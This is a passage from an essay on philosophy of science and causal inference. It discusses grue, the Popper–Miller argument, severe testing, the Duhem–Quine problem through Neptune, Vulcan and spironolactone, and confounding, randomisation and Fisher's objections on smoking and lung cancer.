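If two claims both imply the same evidence, Bayes' theorem multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Martin and colleagues quote Popper, who called this result "shattering". His example was the evidence available in 1917 about gravitation, which he took to be equally compatible with Newton's theory and Einstein's. He added that any claim has rivals of this kind, whatever the evidence.

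The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in 1955 to make a similar point. A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before some future date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is green, and therefore also grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first seen after 2099.

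A causal claim can have a rival that fits all the same evidence. Suppose a drug has lowered fever in everyone who has taken it. Say that a drug "lowraises" fever if it lowers fever in people who first take it before 2100 and raises it in people who first take it later. The results so far fit "this drug lowraises fever" as well as "this drug lowers fever". Even a perfect trial this year could not distinguish the two claims, because both imply the same result for everyone in it. Nobody would take the "lowraises" claim seriously, but the reason for rejecting it must come from something other than the patients' results.

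One explanation is that the odd claim mentions a date. *Induction and Confirmation* gives Goodman's reply, which uses a second invented word, "bleen", meaning blue if first observed before the date and green if not. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as grue if first observed before 2100 and bleen if not. Goodman's own solution was that good inductions use words with a history of normal use. Most philosophers disliked this, since it seems to make the strength of evidence depend on which language people speak.

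Others say that green things really resemble one another and grue things do not, or that the green hypothesis is simpler. Choosing the right categories is also a practical problem in causal research. According to *Green and grue causal variables*, the philosopher Peter Spirtes showed in 2007 that two sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. The article examines whether a preference for simpler systems, or for variables that someone could intervene on, would help researchers choose between them.

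*Counterfactuals and Grue* describes a popular approach that appeals to what would have happened otherwise. If nobody had observed a particular green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. Similarly, a patient whose fever fell this year would presumably have responded the same way in 2100, because nothing known about the body or the drug depends on the year. This seems the right reason to reject the odd claim. But that knowledge also comes from cases before 2100, and it has rivals of the same kind.

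Favourable cases therefore support a causal claim only when combined with a prior judgement about which claims are plausible. Costa defends the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view that probability extends logic to incomplete information. On this view, induction requires only coherence, not an assumption that nature is uniform. A person's probabilities are coherent if they fit together and change as Bayes' theorem requires. Coherence is a good rule for revising beliefs, but it does not determine which beliefs to begin with. Someone who began by thinking "lowraises" much more probable than "lowers" could be coherent and would still think so after any number of recoveries.

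Refutation does not distinguish the two claims before 2100 either, since both have survived every test so far.

### The Popper–Miller argument

In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller argued in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* that evidence never gives inductive support, whatever the starting probabilities. They presented their argument as one more in a series that Hume had begun.

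The argument measures support by the change in probability, P(H | E) − P(H), and runs as follows:

1. Any claim H is logically equivalent to "H or E" together with "H or not E".
2. E implies "H or E", so any support that E gives to this part is deductive.
3. The other part, "H or not E", is everything in H that goes beyond E.
4. Unless E or H already has an extreme probability, E lowers the probability of "H or not E".
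5. The change in the probability of H is the sum of the changes in the two parts.
6. So all the support that E gives H is deductive, and E counts against whatever in H goes beyond it.

Step 4 looks surprising but is easy to prove. "H or not E" is false only if E is true and H is false. Before anyone learns E, the possibility that E is false adds to the probability of "H or not E", and learning E removes that possibility.

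Two loaves of bread illustrate the argument. Let H be "both loaves nourish" and E be "the first loaf nourishes". On Laplace's assumptions, the probabilities change like this when someone eats the first loaf and it nourishes them:

| Statement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loaves nourish (H) | 1/3 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| H or E | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| H or not E | 5/6 | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| The second loaf nourishes | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1/6 |

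The first three rows match what Popper and Miller say, since 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. But the last row shows what is wrong with step 3. Anyone who has eaten the first loaf would naturally say that H adds a claim about the second loaf, which has become more likely to nourish. "Both loaves nourish, or the first does not" is an odd way to express what H adds, because half of it denies the evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to step 3 soon after the paper appeared, and Popper and Miller defended it.

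Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, sets that dispute aside and attacks step 2. He describes two cases with the same deductive relations between claim and evidence but different probabilities. In the first, the evidence raises the probability of "H or E" from 0.7 to 1 and supports H overall by 0.1. In the second, it raises the probability of "H or E" from 0.9 to 1 and counts against H overall by 0.1. Deduction cannot explain the difference, because E implies "H or E" in both cases and implication has no degrees. Eells concludes that the size of the change in probability reflects inductive support, even when the evidence implies the statement it supports.

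Eells's reply seems right, and the loaf example makes a simpler case against Popper and Miller's argument. Their theorem is correct, but it does not show that experience of one loaf cannot support a belief about another. It also does not justify Laplace's assumptions. For someone who treats the loaves as independent, the first is no evidence about the second.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains evidential support without assigning probabilities to claims. Mayo and Spanos (2004), in *When Can Risk-Factor Epidemiology Provide Reliable Tests?*, argue that a claim can agree with the data too easily for agreement alone to count as a test. In her account, a claim has support when it passes a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false.

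The swamp test was weak by this standard because malaria would probably have fallen even if swamp gas were harmless. Manson's experiment was a severe test, since his volunteer would almost certainly have stayed well if mosquitoes did not carry malaria. A Bayesian would also consider how likely each result was if the hypothesis were false.

Severity can also be expressed as a number. In the invented trial with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated people, the death rate was 0.3 percentage points lower with the drug, with a standard error of about 1.32 points. If the true benefit were exactly 3 points, the observed benefit would be 2.7 points too low, or about 2.05 standard errors. The observed benefit would then have been larger than 0.3 points about 98 per cent of the time, and even more often if the true benefit were above 3 points. The claim that the drug lowers the death rate by less than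 3 points therefore passes with a severity of about 0.98.

For "the benefit is under 1 point", the gap is only 0.7 points, or 0.53 standard errors, and the severity is about 0.70. For "the drug lowers the death rate", the question is how often a useless drug would have shown a smaller benefit than 0.3 points, and the answer is about 59 per cent of the time. The larger trial, with the same death rates but 100,000 people in each group, gives very different results:

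| Claim | Severity, 1,000 per group | Severity, 100,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is under 3 points | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| The benefit is under 1 point | 0.70 | almost 1 |
| The drug lowers the death rate | 0.59 | 0.99 |

Under the 5 per cent rule, the smaller trial rejected neither "the drug has no effect" nor "the drug prevents some deaths". Severity is more informative because it shows that the trial was good evidence against a large benefit but almost no evidence for a small one.

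Whether evidence supports a causal claim also depends on how researchers arrived at the claim. Mayo and Spanos warn that someone who searches through several factors and reports only the impressive correlations will probably report one that is not real. If 20 factors have no effect and each is tested independently at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 64 per cent. But they accept that researchers can sometimes use the same data both to find a cause and to test it. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up, there was no doubt that something had caused the disaster, and they think investigators could reliably use the same evidence to identify the overheated tiles and to test that explanation.

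Mayo and Spanos also distinguish whether an association is real from what explains it. The figures in the table concern only the size of the difference in death rates. They support a causal claim about the drug only if the two groups were otherwise alike and the statistical assumptions behind the standard error hold.

A severity of 0.98 does not mean that the claim is 98 per cent likely to be true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which only 10 work, and their test passes every drug that works and 5 per cent of those that don't. About 60 drugs will pass, and about 50 of them will be useless, even though a useless drug had a 95 per cent chance of failing. The other 999 drugs don't affect how well the test probed a particular drug, but a patient deciding whether to take that drug needs to take them into account, using something like Bayes' theorem.

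Severity does not remove Hume's problem either. No trial today would detect that a drug will start raising fevers in 2100, so no trial has severely tested the claim that the drug will keep lowering them. Popper accepted this. He valued severe tests, but as Mayo and Spanos note, he denied that even the best-tested theory could be regarded as reliable. They think severe tests do give people reliable knowledge of what would happen in certain experiments. Anyone who takes a medicine because it did well in trials relies on this kind of knowledge.

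## Why a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false

The swamp test relied on the auxiliary assumption that no gas drifted in from the next valley. If malaria had not fallen, either the swamp-gas theory or this assumption would have been false, but the result would not have shown which.

In general, let H be the claim under test, A an auxiliary assumption, and O an observation that follows from H and A together:

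1. If H and A are both true, then O.
2. Not O.
3. So H and A are not both true.

If a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together imply a prediction, and the prediction fails, then by modus tollens H and A cannot both be true. Either or both could be false. Real predictions often depend on many auxiliary assumptions. With ten, the failed prediction is consistent with 2,047 of the 2,048 (2¹¹) combinations of true and false statements, all except the one in which H and all ten assumptions are true.

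If the auxiliary assumptions A are true, the failed prediction shows that the hypothesis H is false, but this refutation is only as secure as A. Many auxiliary assumptions are themselves general causal claims, for example about how heat affects a thermometer, and no number of observations can prove such claims.

### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, although the two made rather different claims.

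Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis in isolation. In one of his examples, F. E. Neumann had assumed that the waves of polarised light vibrate in a particular direction. Otto Wiener deduced from this that a beam meeting its own reflection should produce light and dark bands. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness depends on average potential energy instead, Wiener's result is consistent with Neumann's assumption.

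Duhem took the same view of a more famous experiment, Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and water. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that this refuted Newton's assumptions as a whole, but not necessarily the idea that light consists of projectiles. He thought physicists could have built another projectile theory that fit Foucault's result if they had wanted to. His caution was reasonable, since physicists now describe light in terms of particles, though not the kind Newton proposed.

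Duhem made this claim about physics and contrasted it with physiology. A physiologist who thinks that certain nerve roots control movement can cut one and see whether the animal loses movement but keeps sensation. The physiologist can leave the theory "outside the door of the laboratory", whereas a physicist needs theory even to read the instruments. But Duhem admitted that physiologists also rely on physics when they use thermometers and other instruments, and he concluded that the difference matters little from the standpoint of logic. The problem therefore affects medical causal claims too.

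Quine (1951) went much further, arguing in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that we can test our beliefs against experience only as a whole, and that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of the others. Someone who sees a black swan can keep the belief that all swans are white by pleading hallucination, or even by changing the laws of logic. Quine added that no statement is immune to revision, and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up a law of logic.

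Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's claim does not imply Quine's, although many readers have thought it does. The logic supports Joy. After a failed prediction, we can always remove the contradiction by giving up A. To explain the observed result, we also need a new assumption that, together with H, implies it. We can always say that the observer was hallucinating, but being able to say so is no reason to believe it, and nothing guarantees that a believable assumption exists.

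### Popper's rules against evasion

Popper had considered this kind of defence long before Quine's essay. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he discusses "conventionalists", who regard laws of nature as human conventions that no experiment can contradict. They can protect a law by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, changing a definition, or doubting the experimenter or the skill of the theorist who made the prediction. Popper called their objections to his view "incontestable", so he relied on rules of method to forbid such moves.

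Popper's main rule is that scientists may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. "Gas drifted in from the next valley" passes if its proposer also predicts, say, that draining that valley too will reduce malaria. "Some undetectable gas remained" fails. Popper also allowed changes of definition, but only if scientists then retest the system as if it were new. They may reject a repeatable experiment only in light of other experiments.

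Philosophers call a hypothesis "ad hoc" if someone adds it merely to save a theory from a bad result, but it can be hard to tell whether a hypothesis fits that description. Popper's example came from the physicists George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz, who suggested that objects contract as they move through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. This explained why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Popper wrote that the contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. He later acknowledged that this was a mistake, because physicists can test the hypothesis, though he still thought it less testable than Einstein's theory.

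Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, objects to rejecting hypotheses as ad hoc. If a hypothesis is suspect because someone invented it to fit a known result, the same hypothesis could be acceptable from one person and unacceptable from another. Norton thinks we should instead ask how well the evidence supports it. This is a good objection to judging hypotheses by their history, but it has less force against Popper's rule about testability, since a hypothesis's testability does not depend on who proposed it or why.

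However, the rule tells investigators only which changes they may try. It doesn't identify the false assumption, as two problems in astronomy show.

### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and it soon failed to follow its predicted path. By 1832 it was half an arcminute behind its predicted position, and by 1844 it was two arcminutes behind, although astronomers expected planetary theory to be accurate to within a few arcseconds (Bamford, 1989, *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*). (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute.) In June 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that no ellipse would fit the observations, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn.

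Newton's law of gravitation did not predict the path of Uranus by itself. Astronomers also had to assume that they knew of every body that pulled on the planet noticeably, and that nothing else disturbed it. They considered several ways to explain the error:

- A comet had knocked Uranus off course. This would have given the planet one ellipse before the collision and another afterwards, but no ellipse fitted even the observations made since 1781.
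- A cosmic fluid was slowing it down. Such a fluid should have had visible effects elsewhere in the solar system, and nobody had found any.
- Uranus had an unseen moon. A moon heavy enough to matter would have been too large to miss.
- The law of gravitation was slightly wrong. Friedrich Bessel had suggested in the 1820s that gravity might vary with the kind of matter, but experiments went against this.
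- There was an unknown planet further out.

Le Verrier and the English mathematician John Couch Adams each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. Johann Galle looked for it from Berlin on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position. According to Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*, the astronomer Johann Encke told Le Verrier that this was the "most outstanding conceivable proof of the validity of universal gravitation". The discovery was impressive evidence for the law, but treating it as proof affirms the consequent.

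Popper said that the motion of Uranus had seemed at first sight to refute Newton's theory, and that proposing a new planet was a legitimate way to save it because astronomers could look for the planet. Bamford argues that there was no apparent refutation to avoid. A failed prediction counts against a theory only if there is good reason to believe the other assumptions behind the prediction, and there was little reason to believe that astronomers knew of every planet. Nobody had searched beyond Uranus before 1845, and Neptune is so faint that it looked like any of tens of thousands of stars. Joseph Lalande had recorded it twice in May 1795. The two positions differed because the planet had moved, but Lalande thought it was a star, so he assumed that he had made a mistake and discarded the earlier position.

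Bamford's point seems right, and it applies well beyond astronomy. Before asking whether a failed prediction refutes a causal claim, we should ask what evidence supported each auxiliary assumption.

Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newton's theory predicts. The point of the orbit closest to the sun moves slowly round, about 43 arcseconds a century further than predicted. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. This proposal also satisfied Popper's rule, because astronomers could look for the planet near the sun or crossing its face. They searched for decades without finding it. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, gives the extra 43 arcseconds without another planet.

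The failed predictions about Uranus and Mercury had the same logical form, and Le Verrier responded to both in the same way, but he was right only about Uranus. Astronomers could find this out only by testing each new auxiliary assumption separately. Popper's rule was useful in both cases because it favoured assumptions that they could test.

### Einstein and the ether drift

Einstein did not give up theories quickly. According to Norton, Einstein and Michele Besso calculated in 1913 that an early version of general relativity accounted for only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds. Einstein is not known to have complained about the shortfall, and he kept the theory for two more years, until its other faults had become undeniable.

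In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller reported that he had detected the earth's motion through the ether. This contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905, which implies that the speed of light is the same in every direction. Miller was president of the American Physical Society and was using parts of the apparatus from Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887, so physicists could not easily ignore him. Popper later praised Einstein for saying at once that he would give up his theory if others confirmed the result. Einstein did say that the theory could not survive a confirmed result, but Norton points out that he immediately added that there was "as good as no probability at all" that Miller was right. Einstein gave technical reasons and told his readers they would do better to bet against Miller.

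Doubting the experimenter is one of the moves on Popper's list, but Einstein had reasons to doubt Miller. Michelson and Morley had found no such drift, and Einstein pointed to particular weaknesses in Miller's work. He was also right. In 1955 the physicist Robert Shankland and colleagues re-examined Miller's records and attributed most of the apparent drift to temperature differences. But Einstein had judged, without waiting for further experiments, that an error by Miller was much more probable than an error in relativity. Popper's rules do not explain what could justify that judgement, because Popper denied that evidence makes theories probable.

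### What the Ontario data refuted

In medicine, the auxiliary assumptions often concern who the patients are and how doctors treat them. Koch, Otarola and Kirschbaum (2005), in *A landmark for popperian epidemiology*, claim that data from Ontario refuted RALES, a large clinical trial of spironolactone, a drug for severe heart failure. The trial randomly assigned 822 patients to the drug and 841 to a placebo, on top of their usual treatment. Over about two years, 30 per cent fewer patients died on the drug than on the placebo. One known danger of the drug is hyperkalaemia, too much potassium in the blood, but fewer than 2 per cent of patients in each group had a serious case.

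After the results came out in 1999, doctors in Ontario began to prescribe spironolactone much more often. A study of health records there covered patients who had been in hospital with heart failure:

| Per 1,000 patients | Early in the study | Late 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for spironolactone | 34 (1994), 30 (1999) | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 (1994) | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 (1994) | 2.0 |

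Koch and colleagues present this as modus tollens. If spironolactone causes few complications from hyperkalaemia, it will cause few in Ontario. It caused many in Ontario, so the original claim is false.

But Koch and colleagues report that the trial excluded heart failure patients with diabetes, poor kidney function or a history of high potassium, and that it monitored participants closely with laboratory tests. Doctors elsewhere had already reported that many people receiving the drug would not have qualified for the trial. The prediction for Ontario therefore depended on the auxiliary assumption that patients and care there were like those in the trial.

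Koch and colleagues recognise this and list 17 conditions of the trial, but they then argue that if Ontario failed to meet even one of them, the trial's claim "would result refuted". This gets the logic backwards. Suppose the claim and the 17 conditions together imply that complications will be rare. If complications are common but one of the conditions did not hold, the claim may still be true. They even say that complications would be minimal if doctors followed guidelines based on the trial's criteria, which assumes that the trial was right about the patients it studied.

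The Ontario data did count strongly against a broader claim, that spironolactone is safe for heart-failure patients as doctors ordinarily prescribe it. This was worth knowing because doctors seem to have been acting on that claim. Even this refutation needs the auxiliary assumption that the increased prescribing caused the extra admissions. The records show that prescriptions and admissions rose together across a population, but a critic could suggest that the extra admissions had another cause. The timing and the drug's known effect on potassium make this unlikely. The data did not refute the trial's narrower claim about closely monitored patients, and Koch and colleagues' argument does not concern the 30 per cent fall in deaths.

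### Dividing the blame by probability

The philosopher Jon Dorling thought probability could show how a failed prediction should affect H and A separately. In his example, the moon seemed to be gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had apparently derived the observed acceleration from Newton's theory, and scientists hailed this as a triumph. Adams then found an error in Laplace's mathematics. With the error corrected, the theory no longer matched the observations, but scientists treated this as only a minor embarrassment. They seemed to count evidence only when it favoured Newton.

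Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that they were being reasonable. Let H be Newton's theory and A the assumption that tidal friction and similar effects are too weak to matter. (If the tides slow the earth's rotation, days get longer and the moon appears to speed up.) Suppose H has a probability of 0.9 before the failure and A has a probability of 0.6, and that the two are independent. The probability that both are true is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the other cases follow in the same way:

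| Newton's theory (H) | Tides too weak to matter (A) | Probability before | Probability of the observed result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01800 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00200 |

The products add up to 0.02006. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of H is the share of this total from the rows where H is true, which is (0 + 0.018) / 0.02006, or about 0.897. The new probability of A is (0 + 0.00006) / 0.02006, or about 0.003. The failed prediction hardly changes the probability of Newton's theory, but it makes the assumption about tides almost certainly false.

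The 0.05 is the chance that an unknown influence would produce the observed speeding-up to within about 10 per cent. The 0.001 is lower because Dorling estimates that only about 1 in 50 of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by their probability, would lead anyone to expect an effect of roughly this size, and 1/50 times 0.05 is 0.001. A less precise measurement would have raised both figures in the same proportion and left the answers unchanged.

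Changing the other numbers matters more:

| What changes | H after the failure | A after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (H starts at 0.9, A at 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| H starts at 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.015 |
| H starts at 0.6, A at 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| A starts at 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| All rivals to H predict the result for certain | 0.23 | 0.75 |

In the first four rows, the probability of A falls far more than that of H, even where A started out more probable. Dorling shows that the less probable statement is often not the one that loses more probability. How much each loses depends mostly on whether the rivals to H could have explained the result. In the last row they can, so the 0.001 becomes 1, the probability of H falls sharply, and A becomes more probable than before.

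This helps explain why failed predictions do more damage in some subjects than in others. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer under capitalism. Marx's defenders could blame an auxiliary assumption, such as one about how much power workers had within the system. But the failure still badly damaged Marx's theory, because rival theories had led people to expect living standards to rise.

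Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that the calculation describes how someone might assign blame but doesn't show which assumption is at fault. If we swap H and A throughout, so that A starts at 0.9 and few alternatives to A could explain the result, the probability of Newton's theory falls to 0.003 instead. The answer depends on the starting beliefs of whoever does the calculation. Mayo also distinguishes having no good grounds to blame Newton's theory from having good grounds to attribute the failure to tidal friction. The failed prediction alone gave scientists at most the former. To show that tidal friction was responsible, they needed a severe test of that claim.

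Tidal friction does slow the earth's rotation, but Mayo is right that the calculation could not have established this. The 0.003 comes largely from the estimate that only 1 in 50 rivals could explain the result, and that estimate needs its own evidence. As evidence, Dorling points out that most serious rivals to Newton's theory had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, so they couldn't easily produce a steady speeding-up either. His analysis is useful because it shows which facts scientists should debate, but it can't replace that debate.

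### Refutation as comparison between models

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, goes further than Dorling and treats all refutation as a comparison between models, each of which combines a theory with its auxiliary assumptions. On this account, evidence eliminates a model when it makes the model's probability negligible compared with a rival's. Costa says this resolves the Duhem–Quine problem.

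For Uranus, Costa follows a calculation by E. T. Jaynes that compares two explanations of the errors in the planet's predicted positions. One is an unknown planet and the other is random error in the measurements. The evidence multiplies the odds on the planet by

(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp(½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²)

Here *z* measures how closely the errors match the pattern such a planet would cause. The quantity λ is large when the hypothesis allows the planet a wide range of possible effects compared with the noise in the data. Suppose λ is 100. If *z* is 5, the odds that the planet exists rise about 24,000-fold. If *z* is only 1, they fall to about a sixth of what they were, because a flexible hypothesis that barely improves the fit loses credibility. This is a good account of what is wrong with many ad hoc rescues, because it penalises them for being too adjustable, whatever the motives behind them.

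But both explanations in this calculation assume Newton's law. If the law is true, a large value of *z* supports an unknown planet over random error. The calculation does not compare the law with a different law of gravity, so a large *z* cannot by itself show that Newton's theory should have been kept.

The calculation for Mercury does compare theories. Costa supposes that Vulcan, if it existed, might have added or subtracted about 20 arcseconds a century. Observing 43 would then have been somewhat surprising, and it favours general relativity by about 400 to 1. Costa also includes the failed searches for Vulcan, which he treats as a measurement of zero effect with an uncertainty of 5 arcseconds. This raises the ratio above 10¹⁷ to 1.

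That figure depends heavily on the uncertainty. If the searches left an uncertainty of 10 arcseconds instead of 5, the ratio would be only about 2 million to 1. That is still overwhelming, so Costa's conclusion about Vulcan holds, but the exact figure means little. He also concludes that no permissible change could rescue Newton's theory, although he has tested only one kind. Newton's theory with some other disturbing influence would be a different model, and the probability of 43 arcseconds would have to be calculated for that model too. Deciding which models to include therefore means deciding which auxiliary assumptions to consider changing.

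Not every refutation needs a successful rival. A trustworthy report of an S1 thread holding 2 lbs is enough to reject the law about S1 threads before anyone has proposed another. Costa's account works better for large theories with many auxiliary assumptions, where what went wrong is rarely obvious and a working alternative makes a great difference.

### Anomalies and research programmes

Astronomers knew about Mercury's extra motion for more than half a century before Einstein explained it, and they kept using Newton's theory. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that this is normal. He called such unexplained results anomalies, and pointed out that every major theory has some. Scientists who share a theory usually treat an anomaly as a puzzle, and if they can't solve it, they blame themselves or set it aside for later. They begin to doubt the theory only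 when anomalies become especially troublesome, and even then they keep it until they have another to replace it.

This describes the history of Mercury well, and there is a practical reason for such patience. In 1900, Newton's theory still predicted eclipses and the paths of comets very accurately, and astronomers had nothing to replace it. That was a reason to keep using the theory, but not to believe it was exactly true. An astronomer could have used Newton's law every day while suspecting that it was slightly wrong near the sun.

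The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to explain when such patience is reasonable. He judged whole research programmes, meaning series of theories that share a "hard core", such as Newton's laws. Scientists respond to anomalies by changing the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away known results.

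By this standard, the search for Neptune was progressive, because it led astronomers to a planet they had never identified. Astronomers also predicted another planet, Vulcan, but that prediction failed. Suppose Newton's defenders had then said that dust was hiding Vulcan and, when nobody found the dust, that Vulcan was made of invisible matter. Each step would have kept the law of gravitation consistent with the observations, but the programme would have been degenerating, because none of the new predictions came true.

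Lakatos's test improves on Popper's rule by taking into account whether the new predictions succeed as well as whether scientists can test them. But it sets no deadline for their success. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. Mayo notes that Lakatos also conceded that a defender could save any hard core in a progressive way, so progress alone does not show that the core is true.

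Bamford thinks Lakatos accepted too much of Popper's picture, in which anomalies constantly threaten major theories and scientists keep those theories only through a certain dogmatism. If astronomers had little reason to believe they knew of every planet, they could doubt it without dogmatism when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. Mercury was different by 1900, because decades of searching had given them good reason to believe Vulcan did not exist. This evidence for the auxiliary assumption was strong enough for Mercury's anomaly to count seriously against Newton's law, even though nobody yet had a better one.

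## What data can settle about cause and effect

Many causal claims rest on the auxiliary assumption that no confounder explains the pattern in the data, and collecting more data of the same kind does not test it. Suppose 20 per cent of people who work with a certain chemical get a disease, compared with 10 per cent of people who don't. The obvious explanation is that the chemical doubles the risk. But suppose it is harmless, and the real cause is a polluted well near the factory, which raises the risk from 6.7 to 23.3 per cent. If 80 per cent of the exposed people drink from the well and only 20 per cent of the others do, the overall figures come out the same:

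| | Drink from the well | Do not | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the chemical | 560 of 2,400 ill (23.3%) | 40 of 600 ill (6.7%) | 600 of 3,000 ill (20%) |
| Not exposed | 140 of 600 ill (23.3%) | 160 of 2,400 ill (6.7%) | 300 of 3,000 ill (10%) |

An investigator who knows only the last column can't tell whether the chemical or the well caused the extra cases, however many people the study covers, because both explanations imply the same percentages. They have different implications for what would happen if the factory stopped using the chemical. This would prevent 300 of the 600 cases among exposed people if the chemical doubles the risk, but none if the well is the cause. So even observing every case doesn't close Hume's gap between one event following another and being caused by it.

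The same figures also fit a chemical that protects people. If it cuts everyone's risk by a tenth, and the well raises the risk of unexposed people from 5.9 to 26.3 per cent, then 20 per cent of the exposed and 10 per cent of the unexposed still fall ill. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, argues that the paradox does not make all arguments from association to causation equally suspect.

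*The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* (Ward, 2009) explains that confounding arises when the comparison group is a poor substitute for what would have happened to the exposed people without the exposure. If exposed people had more disease because more of them drank from a contaminated well, anyone who knew about the well could compare exposed and unexposed people who drink from it, and would find equal rates. But other confounders might remain. Ward points out that investigators who adjust for the factors they have recorded must assume that no unrecorded factor matters, and that this assumption often lacks good theoretical support.

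### What randomisation adds

The statistician R. A. Fisher liked the example that Britain had many divorces in years when it imported many apples. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) explained that when A and B are associated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. Assigning A at random rules out the last two possibilities "at a blow", because only chance determines who gets A. Fisher insisted on using real dice or tables of random numbers because people are bad at choosing at random and, when asked to think of a playing card, pick the Queen of Diamonds far too often.

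If a coin toss decided who worked with the chemical, people who drank from the well would be no more likely than others to be in the exposed group. The same would be true of every other factor, including those nobody had thought of. This is the main advantage of randomisation over adjustment, which deals only with factors investigators have measured.

Random assignment makes large differences between the groups unlikely but does not rule them out. Suppose half the population drinks from the well. With ten people in each group, the shares of well-drinkers will differ by 60 percentage points or more in about 1 trial in 85. With 3,000 in each group, the shares will differ by more than 2.6 points in only about 1 trial in 20, and a 2.6-point gap would change the difference in disease rates by only about 0.4 points.

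The philosopher John Worrall, whom Ward quotes, objects that any particular trial may still be unbalanced in some way that affects the outcome. That is true, but the standard error already allows for chance imbalances. The objection is a good reason to distrust small trials, but a weaker reason to distrust large ones.

Randomisation also balances the groups only at the start. If people who feel worse drop out of one group more often than the other, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Doctors who know which patients received a drug may treat them differently in other ways. As with spironolactone, the people in the trial may also be unlike other patients. Ward cites a review which found that only 632 of an estimated 36,000 people with schizophrenia would have met the basic requirements for a trial of antipsychotic drugs. A randomised trial therefore still depends on some auxiliary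 assumptions, though far fewer than an observational study does.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Nobody could run such a trial on smoking. As Fisher noted, it would have meant forbidding a thousand teenagers to smoke and forcing another thousand to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. The epidemiologists Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll had instead compared about 1,500 hospital patients with lung cancer and a similar number with other conditions. Cigarette smokers, especially heavy ones, were more common among the cancer patients. Nineteen studies had since found the same association, but Fisher called them "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". He had a point, because a hidden factor that produced the association in one study would produce it in the others too.

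Fisher suggested that cancer might cause smoking, because slight chronic inflammation comes years before lung cancer and might lead people to smoke more for comfort. But he thought a common cause was more likely, and proposed that genes influence both whether people smoke and whether they get cancer. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, and it seemed to him that people differ by nature in their taste for cigarettes or pipes.

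He also had evidence that seemed to count against the causal claim. If smoke causes cancer by passing over the lining of the airways, inhaling it should raise the risk. Yet in Hill and Doll's survey, a smaller share of the cancer patients than of the other patients said they inhaled. This was especially odd because heavy smokers inhaled more often and also had more cancer, so inhaling should have been more common among the cancer patients even if it had no effect.

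Hill and Doll thought the patients had probably misunderstood the question about inhaling. This is a typical auxiliary assumption, and Fisher complained that they had missed a chance to test it when they later surveyed about 40,000 doctors without asking whether they inhaled.

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues calculated how strong Fisher's hidden factor would have to be. Smokers had about nine times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about sixty times (Zwahlen 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*).

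Let p₁ be the share of smokers with the factor and p₀ the share of non-smokers with it. Let a be the risk of cancer with the factor and b the risk without it. If smoking itself has no effect, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

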